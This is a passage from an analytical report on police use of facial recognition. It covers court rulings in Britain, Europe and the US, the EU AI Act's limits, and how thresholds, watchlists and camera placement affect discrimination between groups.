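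The judges declined to consider permanent cameras, which they regarded as speculation about the future, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon. Two months after the judgment, Foot (2026) reported in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that the Met's expansion into central London would use dozens of fixed, remotely monitored cameras. The ruling is a weak guide to whether these cameras are lawful, because an officer weighs the reasons for each van deployment, which lasts a few hours, whereas a fixed camera is always there and can make scanning routine.

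Thompson said he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No published report since then appears to show whether the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the case. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Carlo says the appeal will seek to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases. This is largely a proportionality argument, and appeal courts do not normally decide points the claimants chose not to raise at the original hearing. Even a successful appeal might therefore produce clearer rules without limiting the cameras to serious crime.

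### Glukhin v Russia

The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on proportionality in a case with much harsher facts. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of his protest on social media, apparently used facial recognition to identify him, and a week later used the underground's cameras to help locate him there. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his one-person demonstration.

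In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. He had been peaceful and endangered nobody, so using facial recognition to identify and arrest him was not necessary in a democratic society. The court said that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, and it called for detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse.

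Glukhin could not prove directly that police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The court accepted his account, partly because the government did not deny it and offered no other explanation for how police had found him so quickly. That approach could help people who suspect that an unrecorded search led to their arrest.

British courts must take the European court's judgment into account, but they are not bound to follow it. Holgate and Farbey do not mention it, understandably, because nobody in their case raised proportionality. The judgment would be most useful to a claimant whom police had scanned at a peaceful protest. It would be less help to a shopper scanned in Croydon, because the European court was considering the punishment of political speech and did not examine discrimination between ethnic groups.

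### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which includes live facial recognition, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
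- finding a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

Police must be looking for a specific person, assess the effect on fundamental rights, and first get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

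Much of what the Met does would be unlawful under these rules. Theft, the most common reason for arrest at its cameras, is not on the list of offences, and checking whether a supervised offender is obeying a court order is not a permitted purpose. A watchlist of 15,000 people would be hard to describe as a search for specific individuals. One of the Met's own senior officers authorises each deployment.

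The restrictions would reduce the effect of past over-policing on who is listed, because arrests for minor offences could no longer put someone on a list. Police could still look for murder suspects more often in one community than in another. An independent judge could ask about that, but would need figures on earlier deployments to notice a pattern.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law to adopt them, and governments may set stricter limits. The German state of Hesse began live searches around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025, with a judge's approval, for missing people, trafficking victims and terrorist threats. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned event is a minor offence, far outside the Act's list,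 and critics argued that the measure broke EU law. That depends partly on how soon after filming the police compare the faces, because the ban covers only identification without significant delay.

The Act allows retrospective searches, with conditions. Police need approval within 48 hours when they search for a suspect or convicted person, but not when they first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. That exception would cover many ordinary searches of CCTV stills. These conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, possibly until December 2027.

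Since February 2025 the Act has also banned software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It allows software that supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Chicago's automatically calculated risk scores might have fallen under the ban if police had relied on them alone. The Met's Gangs Matrix probably would not have, because officers added people based on police intelligence. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, so it does little to prevent the patrol feedback loop.

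### American constitutional law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts have traditionally held that looking at what someone shows in public is not a search, and in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973) the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world. On that view, police don't need a warrant to compare a photo taken in the street with photos they already hold.

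In two later cases, courts treated prolonged tracking differently. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location records, even though the person had moved about in public. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied this ruling to planes that had photographed most of Baltimore during the day so that police could follow people to and from crime scenes. It found the programme unconstitutional and observed that only some neighbourhoods can take freedom from government intrusion for granted. A city-wide network of live cameras could resemble the Baltimore planes, but a single search using a CCTV image does not. The Supreme Court has not ruled on police facial recognition.

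Police need probable cause to make an arrest, so a person wrongly arrested on weak evidence can sue, as Robert Williams did in Detroit. These suits are difficult to win because officers have "qualified immunity" unless they broke clearly established law, and a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Criminal defendants need to know how the software identified them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the software, its error rates and the other candidates it had returned. The ruling applies only in that state.

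Unequal effects are even harder to challenge, because a constitutional claim requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. Proof that officials knew a policy would harm one group more is not enough. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a study which found that defendants in Georgia charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. The Court upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence because the study did not prove deliberate discrimination in his case. A finding that police scan Black neighbourhoods four times as often as other neighbourhoods would meet the same objection.

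Claimants may be unable to get the records they need to prove discrimination. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants accused prosecutors of choosing them by race and asked for the government's records. The Supreme Court ruled that they first had to show that prosecutors had not prosecuted people of other races in similar situations. That is difficult to show without the records, and a person challenging how police choose facial recognition targets could face a similar obstacle.

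Justice Department rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 once barred police forces that take federal money from practices with an unjustified disparate impact. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such rules, which left enforcement to the government. The department repealed its rules in December 2025. Some state civil rights laws go further than federal law.

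The New York stop-and-frisk case shows that a claim of racial discrimination can still succeed. Judge Scheindlin found that the city had adopted a policy of stopping people from racial groups that appeared often in its crime data, which made race part of the reason for the stops. She could reach that finding because officers had recorded the person's race and the reason for each stop on a form. Detroit has published reports giving the race of the people its officers searched for with facial recognition, but most American departments have not.

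## Which design choices reduce discrimination, and what do they cost?

Courts have left most decisions about facial recognition to the police, so its effect on different groups depends heavily on how each force sets up its system. Better software, clearer photographs and proper checks before an arrest reduce wrong matches, usually without losing many right ones. Rules about who goes on a watchlist and where the cameras stand can make correct matches less unequal between groups, but they also reduce arrests. British forces have worked harder on the software than on the watchlists and camera locations.

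### Choosing and testing the software

Only a better algorithm can reduce false matches and misses at the same time. In laboratory tests, Idemia's algorithm made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. But an upgrade doesn't guarantee equal results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office updated the software for national searches in 2021 and found that it returned seven times as many correct matches. In the same tests, it still produced more false matches for women than for men, and its results differed between racial groups.

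Replacing an algorithm is slow. The Home Office commissioned NPL's tests in winter 2023 and has since bought Idemia's software for a new national matching service, according to its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results. One company's software can't read another's templates, so about 19 million custody photographs also have to be converted again. In its *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec results, the Home Office promised an operational trial early in 2026 and expected the new software to be in use that year. There appears to have been no announcement that the new software has taken over national searches, and police inspectors were still reporting bias in the algorithm in November 2026.

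Essex Police's experience shows why a force should test software on its own streets before buying it. The supplier gave the force results from a 2022 US Department of Homeland Security trial, in which Corsight's software identified 99.8% of people overall and at least 99.3% in every skin-tone group. The force tested the software itself in July 2024, using police officers, and recorded no false matches even at a threshold of 45. On the street in Chelmsford seven months later, the software recognised only about half of the actors on the watchlist, and its recognition rate differed between ethnic groups. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the force's earlier equality assessment had relied on tests of different algorithms used by other forces.

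An early street trial would have taken the force a few months and some money. Instead, the force deployed the system 76 times before it published the result.

Software also changes after the tests. Corsight adjusted its algorithm in response to the Cambridge findings, and Jennings reports that the company says it has reduced the disparity. Neither his assessment nor the force's public explanation mentions an independent test of the adjusted version. Essex's data ethics committee advised regular testing, according to ecda. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues go further in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, proposing that police use only pre-certified technology for high-risk purposes. But certification would delay updates, including those that make the software fairer.

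### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that NPL had found the national search software more likely to suggest the wrong person when officers searched for women, Black people or anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher face-match threshold. Council documents seen by Wilding and Boffey record that this greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

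The public learned of the bias in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had found out only a week earlier, some 14 months after the police chiefs. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's frequent contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

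The Home Office and the council refused to say what threshold police now use, but the Home Office says that at that threshold the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In NPL's test, Cognitec's software performed about that well at 0.8 but not at 0.85, so police have probably gone back to 0.8 or lower.

Police lost less than the fall from 56% to 14% suggests. For every 1,000 searches, the higher threshold removed about 420 lists of possible matches. If about 2% of searches end in a positive match, as in Scotland, only about 20 of those searches would have identified anyone. At least 400 of the lost lists would then have identified no one, and each would have shown an operator one or more innocent people.

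Even so, the higher threshold may have lost police a substantial number of correct identifications. At 25,000 searches a month, a 2% success rate means about 500 identifications, so if the higher threshold had lost half of them, police would have missed about 250 suspects a month. Nobody has published the actual number lost, which is needed to judge the decision. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

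The police chiefs could also have set different thresholds for different crimes. Detectives hunting a murderer might reasonably check 40 lookalikes, but showing an investigator 40 strangers' faces is harder to justify for a bicycle theft.

### Why equal false matches can mean unequal misses

Raising the similarity threshold for a match reduces false matches for everyone, but it causes more misses in any group where two photos of the same person get lower scores.

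In the earlier invented example, strangers' scores averaged 0.20 in group A and 0.25 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose two pictures of the same person score 0.85 on average in A and 0.82 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average in B is lower perhaps because cameras capture darker faces less well. The table gives the results, in per cent, of searches against 10,000 photographs from the same group.

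| Threshold | False matches, A | False matches, B | Misses, A | Misses, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 3.3 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 16 | 34 |

At 0.80 almost nobody in either group is falsely matched, so the gap in false matches hardly matters in practice, even though B's rate is still about 20 times A's. The gap in misses, however, has grown from less than one percentage point to 18. Cognitec's software behaved similarly at 0.9, missing Black men nearly twice as often as white men.

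Misses can harm the group or favour it, depending on the search. A suspect the system misses avoids arrest, but the victim may see nobody charged, and a missing child the system fails to match is not found. False matches affect innocent people, which is a good reason to give these errors more weight than misses.

Essex had the opposite problem, because its software recognised Black people more often than others. The Cambridge researchers said the force could safely lower its threshold of 55, and Essex Police accepts that a lower setting might reduce the difference in recognition. But NPL found significant racial differences in false alerts at 50. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised staying between 50 and 55, and said lowering the threshold to 51 would add 1.7% to identifications and 0.23% to false alerts. The force kept 55, so it has fewer false alerts but may still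 be more likely to recognise a wanted Black person than a wanted white one.

Taylor's figure for false alarms seems to come from NPL's list of 180,000 names. Essex's lists contain about 2,000, so the extra false alarms would be roughly a ninetieth as common, or about one for every 39,000 faces. The force may have been able to lower the threshold further than the advice implied.

### A separate threshold for each group

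Software could in principle apply a different threshold to each group. In the example, a threshold of 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B would give both groups a false match rate of 0.29%, but the system would then miss 8.1% of people in B and 0.13% of people in A. Setting B's threshold at 0.67 would instead equalise the miss rates, but about one search in eight for a person from B would return a stranger. No pair of thresholds equalises both error rates at these low levels, because the software separates B's faces less clearly.

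A design change can sometimes reduce discrimination while causing few extra misses. NPL's results suggest that raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 for Black women alone would have cut their false matches from 9.9% to 1.2%, with roughly one extra miss in 100 searches. The increase in misses would be larger with poor CCTV images.

To use such thresholds, somebody would have to decide which group the person in the picture belongs to. An operator would often have to guess from a blurred image, software that classifies faces makes its own errors, and people of mixed heritage may fit no category. In a live deployment, the system would have to classify every passer-by by race, creating sensitive data that police do not now collect.

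Setting different match thresholds for different races would probably also be unlawful in Britain. Suppose a white man and a Black man each score 0.82 against a suspect's photograph, and the thresholds are 0.80 for white faces and 0.85 for Black ones. Police would investigate only the white man, because of his race. The Equality Act does not allow a public body to justify direct race discrimination by pointing to a good aim. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords ruled against a council that let people swim free from state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, even though the council had meant no harm.

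A force could reply that equal error rates treat nobody less favourably, or rely on the Act's provision for "positive action", which permits proportionate steps to reduce a group's disadvantage. No British court appears to have ruled on either argument. In the United States, a government rule that classifies people by race must pass the courts' strictest test. In 1991, Congress also banned employers from using different pass marks for different races in recruitment tests.

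Terhörst and colleagues (2020) reduced the differences between groups in their tests without using anyone's ethnicity or sex. They sorted templates into clusters of similar faces, calculated a threshold for each cluster and adjusted the scores accordingly. A court would be more likely to treat this method as a neutral rule than one that uses racial categories, and a force may justify a neutral rule even if it affects groups differently. But the clusters may still roughly follow ethnicity, and the method can't recover detail that a bad photograph has lost.

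### Clearer photographs

Essex's four false alerts show what a rule about image quality can and can't prevent. Jennings describes each one:

| Date | Watchlist picture | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2024 | A thumbnail instead of the original | Officers approached the wrong person |
| 18 August 2025 | A file of 1.9 kilobytes | The system should have rejected it |
| 23 August 2025 | A file of 9 kilobytes | It scored 55.19, just above the threshold |
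| 26 August 2025 | A side view of a missing child, 216 kilobytes | It scored 75.46 |

After the first error, Corsight changed the software to reject low-quality pictures, but ten months later the system accepted a 9-kilobyte picture. Jennings calls that picture reasonable, although the recommended size is 100 kilobytes. A force therefore needs to check that its filter works.

Essex now requires a face at least 100 pixels wide on the watchlist and 60 pixels wide in the live image. Those rules would probably have stopped the thumbnail and perhaps the two small files. The picture of the missing child was large enough to pass, and only a check on the angle of the face would have caught it. Raising the threshold would not have been practical, because it would have had to be above 75, and recognition falls rapidly once the threshold reaches 60.

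These rules mainly hinder searches for people of whom police have no good photograph, including some missing people. Officers can often ask a missing person's family for a better one. In a retrospective search, the only image may be a distant CCTV still, so a strict minimum image quality would rule out a search for some crimes. No force seems to have published how many correct identifications come from poor images, so it is hard to say what the minimum should be.

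### Who goes on the list

A watchlist limited to serious offences reduces the influence of past over-policing, because records of serious crimes depend less on where police look. It would also mean giving up the arrests for theft and breaches of court orders that make up much of the Met's total. Nobody has tested how much this would narrow the gap between groups.

Essex Police says that serious offences may justify a watchlist with a wider group of suspects, while lists for less serious offences usually cover only the town where the cameras are. Limiting a list to people linked to the area reduces false alerts roughly in proportion to the number of names removed, but it also leads to fewer arrests. In Croydon, 61% of the offences behind the Met's arrests took place locally, so a strictly local list could have missed up to 39% of the arrests, or about 67 of 173.

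Written criteria do not show how officers apply them. Essex Police also says in its data protection assessment that it will list a person only when this is strictly necessary and less intrusive ways of finding them have failed. Its 2026 lists contained between 1,872 and 2,645 names. Checking each name on a list of 2,200 for ten minutes would take one officer about 46 eight-hour days. The force could check names this thoroughly only if most of them carried over from one deployment to the next, which would be hard to reconcile with its claim that it makes each list for one operation. The force also allows officers to list people who present "a risk of harm" to others, without saying how serious the harm must be.

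Deleting the photographs of people who were arrested but never convicted would protect people like Alvi Choudhury, whose face entered the national database after he was wrongfully arrested as a student. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met's policy of keeping such photographs was unlawful. Since 2017 people without a conviction have been able to ask for deletion, but many do not know that police still have their picture. Automatic deletion would need a reliable link between custody photographs and case outcomes, which police computer systems have often lacked. It is feasible in principle, since police in England and Wales must already delete most unconvicted people's DNA profiles and fingerprints.

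Deleting the photos of people who are arrested and released would prevent some future identifications, because some of those people later offend. Over-policed groups would also remain overrepresented among the convicted people whose photos are kept, because unequal searches lead to unequal convictions as well as unequal arrests.

### Where the cameras go

A force could spread its deployments so that the people it scans resemble the city's population. The drawback in the invented city from earlier is that police would have to do less of their scanning at the station, where Group B made up 40% of the people scanned but only 10% of the city's residents.

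| | Van at the station | Vans spread across the city |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned from A | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| People scanned from B | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts expected | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| B's correct alerts per resident, compared with A's | 18 times | 3 times |
| B's false alerts per resident, compared with A's | 6 times | Equal |

Spreading the cameras evenly cuts the gap in correct alerts from 18-fold to threefold, but police lose a third of their correct alerts. The remaining gap comes from the watchlist, on which group B is overrepresented. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the offences, because losing a third of arrests for rape is much worse than losing a third of arrests for shoplifting. An even spread could also be unfair to a district with more violence, whose residents may want the cameras there.

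As a compromise, police could choose sites at random from places that meet a strict standard based on crimes reported by victims. London has many more eligible hotspots than deployments, so the Met could do this within its existing policy. Officers would lose some of their freedom to return to productive sites, but the force could compare crime in the chosen places with crime in eligible places that were not chosen.

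Consultation often reaches too few of the people affected. Essex Police told ecda that it works closely with local venue managers when choosing sites, and that research on the effects on businesses and individuals had been positive. That research, by the University of Essex, collected 115 survey responses from the public and 20 from businesses, and included 11 follow-up interviews. It also examined about 1,060 online comments, which were more critical than the answers given in the field.

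The case of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid illustrates the combined risk of site choice and poor images. FAS reports that the chain's shops used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and that staff confronted customers after bad matches, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl.

### Whom officers may scan

For phone scans, the most direct safeguard is to require officers to have a specific legal reason for wanting a person's identity and to record that reason before they take the photograph. People in England and Wales generally don't have to give police their name, so a refusal alone should not justify a scan. This rule would address the pattern in South Wales, where officers scanned people from ethnic minorities disproportionately often.

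Restricting officers' use of a facial recognition app could lead to more arrests. Police may arrest a suspect whose name they cannot establish, and a quick scan can avoid that. Without the app, some people would spend hours at a police station instead of a minute on the pavement. A good rule would therefore allow a scan when the alternative is a lawful arrest.

Evidence from stop and search suggests that reducing the number of encounters does not by itself make them more equal. Searches in England and Wales fell from about 541,000 in the year to March 2015 to about 277,000 three years later, while the search rate for Black people rose from about four times the white rate to nine and a half times. Fewer innocent people of every background were searched, which was a gain, but officers' choices became more unequal.

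### Checks before an arrest

The Home Office says that officers "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry" before acting on a national search result. Inspectors have since found that some officers did not check enough. Detroit's rule is stronger because it requires evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face.

British forces could require officers to write down that evidence before an arrest. A few phone calls would probably have cleared Choudhury. This requirement would cause some delay, and a suspect who knows that police are looking may use the time to escape or destroy evidence. An exception for immediate danger would deal with the worst cases.

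The National Police Chiefs' Council said in November 2025 that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national facial recognition searches. Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury two months later. Some forces do not always record their searches, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no wrongful arrests had occurred.

### What disappears with the watchlist

Essex Police deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and the CCTV footage within 31 days, apart from material it needs for an investigation or complaint. Deleting the faces of passers-by protects them from later searches, and the Court of Appeal rightly treated this deletion as crucial. Deleting the watchlist gives most people on it little extra privacy, because police already hold their photographs and records. It also removes the evidence of how officers chose whom to include.

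Once a force deletes a watchlist, an auditor can't count how many people on it were Black, had no conviction or came from outside the area. Nor can anyone check whether the force reused the list, as Garbett suspects the Met of doing. Someone stopped because of an out-of-date entry may find it hard to prove the mistake.

A force could keep the list of record numbers without the photographs, lock it so that only an auditor could open it, and destroy it after a year or two. Before each deployment, it could also publish the number of names by ethnicity, sex, age band, offence and reason for inclusion, and the number carried over from the previous list. Custody records normally include ethnicity, so this would require little beyond staff time. The force would need to round small counts so that nobody could identify an individual.

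Essex Police says it does not collect demographic data on its watchlists, except for occasional in-depth analysis, because it chooses names using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. That reason addresses only direct discrimination, and the force can't detect indirect discrimination without counting how many people from each demographic group are on its watchlists.

The force plans to review alerts, interventions and outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. Its first analysis found no disparity in interventions or arrests after an alert. But treating everyone equally after an alert would not remove the inequality if the list contains too many people from one group, or if the software recognises them more often. Biometric Update reports that the Cambridge researchers also studied who appears on Essex's lists, but Jennings's assessment summarises only their results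 on accuracy.

Misses leave no record, and the force told its ethics committee that it cannot determine whom the algorithm failed to recognise. It has tried to do so once, by replaying the footage from the October 2024 deployment at a threshold of 40. This produced four more alerts, which appeared to be for people on the watchlist, although the comparison was not conclusive. The system had made four correct alerts on the day, so it had apparently found about half of the listed people who walked past. That is much closer to the Cambridge result than to NPL's, although eight people are too few to be sure. Forces could measure the miss rate regularly by adding consenting volunteers to ordinary watchlists and sending them past the cameras.

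### Equality assessments and data protection audits

British forces use equality impact assessments to set out how a policy will affect protected groups. Essex's February 2026 assessment is far more thorough on accuracy than many critics would expect, and includes the false alerts and the unfavourable Cambridge result. However, its section on ethnicity covers only how well the software recognises different faces, not whether past policing affects who is on the watchlist or where the vans go. Jennings expects no difference by socio-economic background, and the action log is empty. He also writes that Cambridge found equitable performance at 55, although the Cambridge researchers had reported a statistically significant difference.

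The ICO audits police forces to check whether they handle personal data lawfully, and it began with South Wales and Gwent in August 2025. Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that the regulator found a "high level of assurance" in their procedures. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* notes that the regulator had agreed the scope with the forces. The published summary did not explain how the forces judged whether a watchlist was necessary and proportionate.

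Essex and Leicestershire followed in March 2026 and West Yorkshire in June, again with the force's consent (ICO, *West Yorkshire Police*, 2026). In August the regulator published combined findings from five forces. Winson reports that it made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part (*Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*). Muncaster reports that forces complied better in live use than in retrospective searches (*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). The ICO's audit of the Met in November 2026 made 29 recommendations, compared with an average of about 21 for the five forces. These totals do not show how serious the problems were.

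| | Essex's assessment | The regulator's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried it out | The officer who authorises Essex's deployments | An outside body, with the force's agreement |
| Main subject | Effects on protected groups | Handling of personal data |
| Software bias | Examined in detail | Forces told to check accuracy and reduce bias |
| Make-up of watchlists | Not examined | Forces told to test for bias |
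| Choice of sites | Not examined | Not among the main areas for improvement |

Both kinds of scrutiny can produce favourable results while a watchlist remains unequal. The ICO gave Essex Police a "reasonable" rating for live facial recognition while the force had suspended its cameras over possible bias. The rating meant the force was managing its data and had reported the problem to the right internal groups.

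The regulator, the ICO, has since gone further in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), telling all forces to test routinely for discriminatory results, including any that arise from "watchlist composition". A force can't follow that advice unless it keeps figures on its watchlists.

### When to stop

Essex Police suspended live facial recognition on 26 August 2025 after its third false alert in nine days, according to Jennings. The force later said it did so because of the Cambridge findings. It resumed in April 2026 at the same threshold, after NPL had found no significant differences at that setting. Based on the force's earlier rate of about ten arrests a month, the pause prevented or delayed around 70. That is a real but modest loss for a force with many other ways of finding people.

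The decision was a matter of judgement because the force had published no rule for when it would stop. The national guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people is too lenient to serve as that rule. A force could scan a million people, wrongly flag 900 and still comply, even if all 900 were Black.

A rule based on false alerts by ethnicity would be fairer but slow to detect a disparity. Suppose 30% of the people scanned are Black, and the force agrees to pause its use of the software and investigate if at least six of the first ten false alerts involve Black people. If everyone scanned faces the same risk of a false alert, the rule would trigger a needless pause about 5% of the time. If Black people face three times the risk that others do, it would detect the disparity only about 54% of the time. The Met recorded ten false alerts in a year, so a serious disparity could easily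 go undetected for more than a year.

Forces should therefore have other triggers for pausing the system that don't depend on rare errors. A missing search log, a failed image filter, an untested software update or an unexplained gap in the make-up of the watchlist can each justify a pause before anyone is wrongly stopped. These rules would sometimes halt a system that was working well, and a dangerous person might walk past while the cameras were off.

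### Harms that no setting removes

In the invented city, the 18-fold gap in correct alerts would remain even with perfect software if the van stayed at the station, because the gap comes from where police put the van and whom they put on the watchlist.

More accurate software could increase the total burden on a heavily policed area. If each deployment produces fewer errors and more arrests, a force has more reason to repeat it, and the same residents pass the cameras more often. Greater accuracy also wouldn't prevent stops of people who are complying with court orders, because the software identifies them correctly.

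Some harm arises before police use the software. Suppose officers find cannabis on an 18-year-old during a search that they would not have made in a richer district. A court convicts him, and he later misses a hearing, which leads to a warrant. His photograph is sharp, the warrant is genuine and the cameras identify him correctly, so the match would pass every check on accuracy and evidence. Someone who carried the same drug in the richer district would have no police photograph, no warrant and no reason to avoid the cameras. Police can reduce that inequality by changing whom they search, or by leaving such warrants off their watchlists.

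## Should live facial recognition be paused, banned or restricted?

Campaigners have four main arguments for stopping live facial recognition. They object to its unequal errors, to whom police look for, to the scanning of people police don't suspect, and to the lack of a specific law. Perfect software would resolve only the first objection, and each objection supports a different remedy.

A ban ends police use indefinitely. A pause, or moratorium, stops it until the police or the government meet certain conditions, such as passing a test. A restriction allows it only for listed purposes. The EU's "ban" is a restriction, because countries can adopt exceptions that let police scan for listed purposes. A milder option is to freeze the number of cameras, as Liberty (2025) requested when the government opened a consultation on new rules.

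### Unequal errors

1. Live facial recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.
2. Police should not use a tool that makes an innocent person's risk of a wrongful stop depend on their colour.
3. So police should stop using it until the errors are equal.

Opponents of a ban usually reply that algorithms improve. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, has made this case for years. In 2020 its researchers Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro pointed out that the best algorithms in the US government's 2019 tests showed little or no difference between demographic groups. ITIF opposes bans and prefers accuracy standards and rules on use.

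McLaughlin and Castro were right about the best algorithms, but police don't always use them. British forces kept searching the national database with Cognitec's software after tests had shown it was biased. The reply therefore works only if software must pass a test before police use it. The Home Office promised in November 2026 to require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race.

Defenders also point out that people make mistakes. According to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of the first 375 American convictions that DNA evidence overturned. But live cameras mostly replace officers, not eyewitnesses. Those officers look for wanted people using photographs, and nobody seems to have measured how often they stop the wrong person.

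Software errors also tend to repeat. Shaun Thompson, whom the Met's cameras misidentified as his brother, could set off another alert whenever he passes police cameras while his brother is on the watchlist. An officer who stops the wrong man is unlikely to make the same mistake with him every week. However, laboratory tests can find a software error before it harms anyone, which is impossible for errors in a witness's memory.

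This argument justifies pausing a particular product until it passes a good test, but not a permanent ban, because the argument's first premise may stop being true.

### Unequal exposure

1. Police choose camera sites and watchlist names partly from records that past policing has shaped.
2. Where police have searched one group more than its offending warranted, those records will lead to more stops and arrests in that group than among people who behaved the same way.
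3. Police should not extend that inequality unless they can show that the affected communities gain enough protection to justify it.
4. No British force has shown this.
5. So police should stop using live cameras, at least until one does.

The reasoning behind the second premise is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown. Police in London use live facial recognition only moderately more in areas where a smaller share of residents are white, and nobody outside the police can count who is on the watchlists.

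The main reply to calls for a ban is that crime victims live in the same communities as the people police arrest. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, shortly after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Fewer than one in five were very confident that officers would treat them with courtesy and respect. The poll was about officers rather than cameras, but it suggests that many people in heavily policed communities want both police protection and fairer treatment.

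This reply makes a total ban harder to defend, because a ban would also protect the man wanted for a rape in Croydon. The reply does much less to justify listing someone who missed a court hearing over cannabis. The argument is therefore a stronger reason for police to remove certain names from a watchlist than to have no watchlist.

In an invented example, police are looking for four people in every 10,000 from group A for serious violence and 20 for minor offences and missed hearings. For group B, the figures are eight and 80. A watchlist of everyone wanted would include 24 people in every 10,000 from A and 88 from B, a ratio of 3.7 to one. Limiting the list to serious violence would reduce the ratio to two to one, and the remaining gap might reflect a real difference in violence.

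Facial recognition cameras can cause old inequalities in arrest warrants to affect people whom officers would otherwise have left alone. Police have too few officers to search hard for everyone wanted over a minor matter, and cameras make those searches easier. A defender of the cameras could say that the inequality is in the warrants, since officers would be looking for the same people anyway, but for this reason that is only partly true.

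### Scanning everyone

1. A live system makes a biometric template of every passer-by, and police have no reason to suspect nearly all of them.
2. Police should not check people whom they have no reason to suspect.
3. No rule can solve this, because the cameras can't find a listed person without scanning everyone else.
4. So the law should prohibit live facial recognition.

Big Brother Watch bases its position on the principle that people in Britain don't have to identify themselves to police unless officers suspect them of something. Privacy International (2026), a London charity that campaigns on surveillance, told the Home Office that live scanning can never be proportionate because it is intrusive and indiscriminate.

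Live facial recognition is more like an officer watching a crowd with a handful of photographs than one carrying out identity checks, because it does not identify passers-by who are not on the watchlist. But it works on a much larger scale, since no officer can memorise 17,000 faces.

The "never" in the second premise is also a strong claim. Suppose police scan a railway station for one afternoon because they have good reason to think a kidnapped child will pass through it. The scan is as indiscriminate as one for shoplifters, but the reason for it is much stronger. Anyone who accepts this scan is treating the premise as a strong presumption, not an absolute rule. Privacy International would still prohibit the scan, although it accepts searching for an abducted person as a valid purpose for other kinds of facial recognition.

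The argument is stronger when it concerns what police might do later. Once cameras are in place, police can look for protesters instead of robbers just by loading a different list. Rules can forbid that, but a later government can relax them. Number-plate cameras are a precedent. Liberty's *New Legal Framework for Law Enforcement Use of Biometrics* (2026) cites reports that a new police app uses AI to pick out "suspicious" journeys from number-plate records. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, added to the worry by telling Tony Blair that she had wanted "the eyes of the state" to be on people at all times. She was describing her earlier plans for the criminal justice system, so she may have meant offenders, but Big Brother Watch took it as a vision for the whole country.

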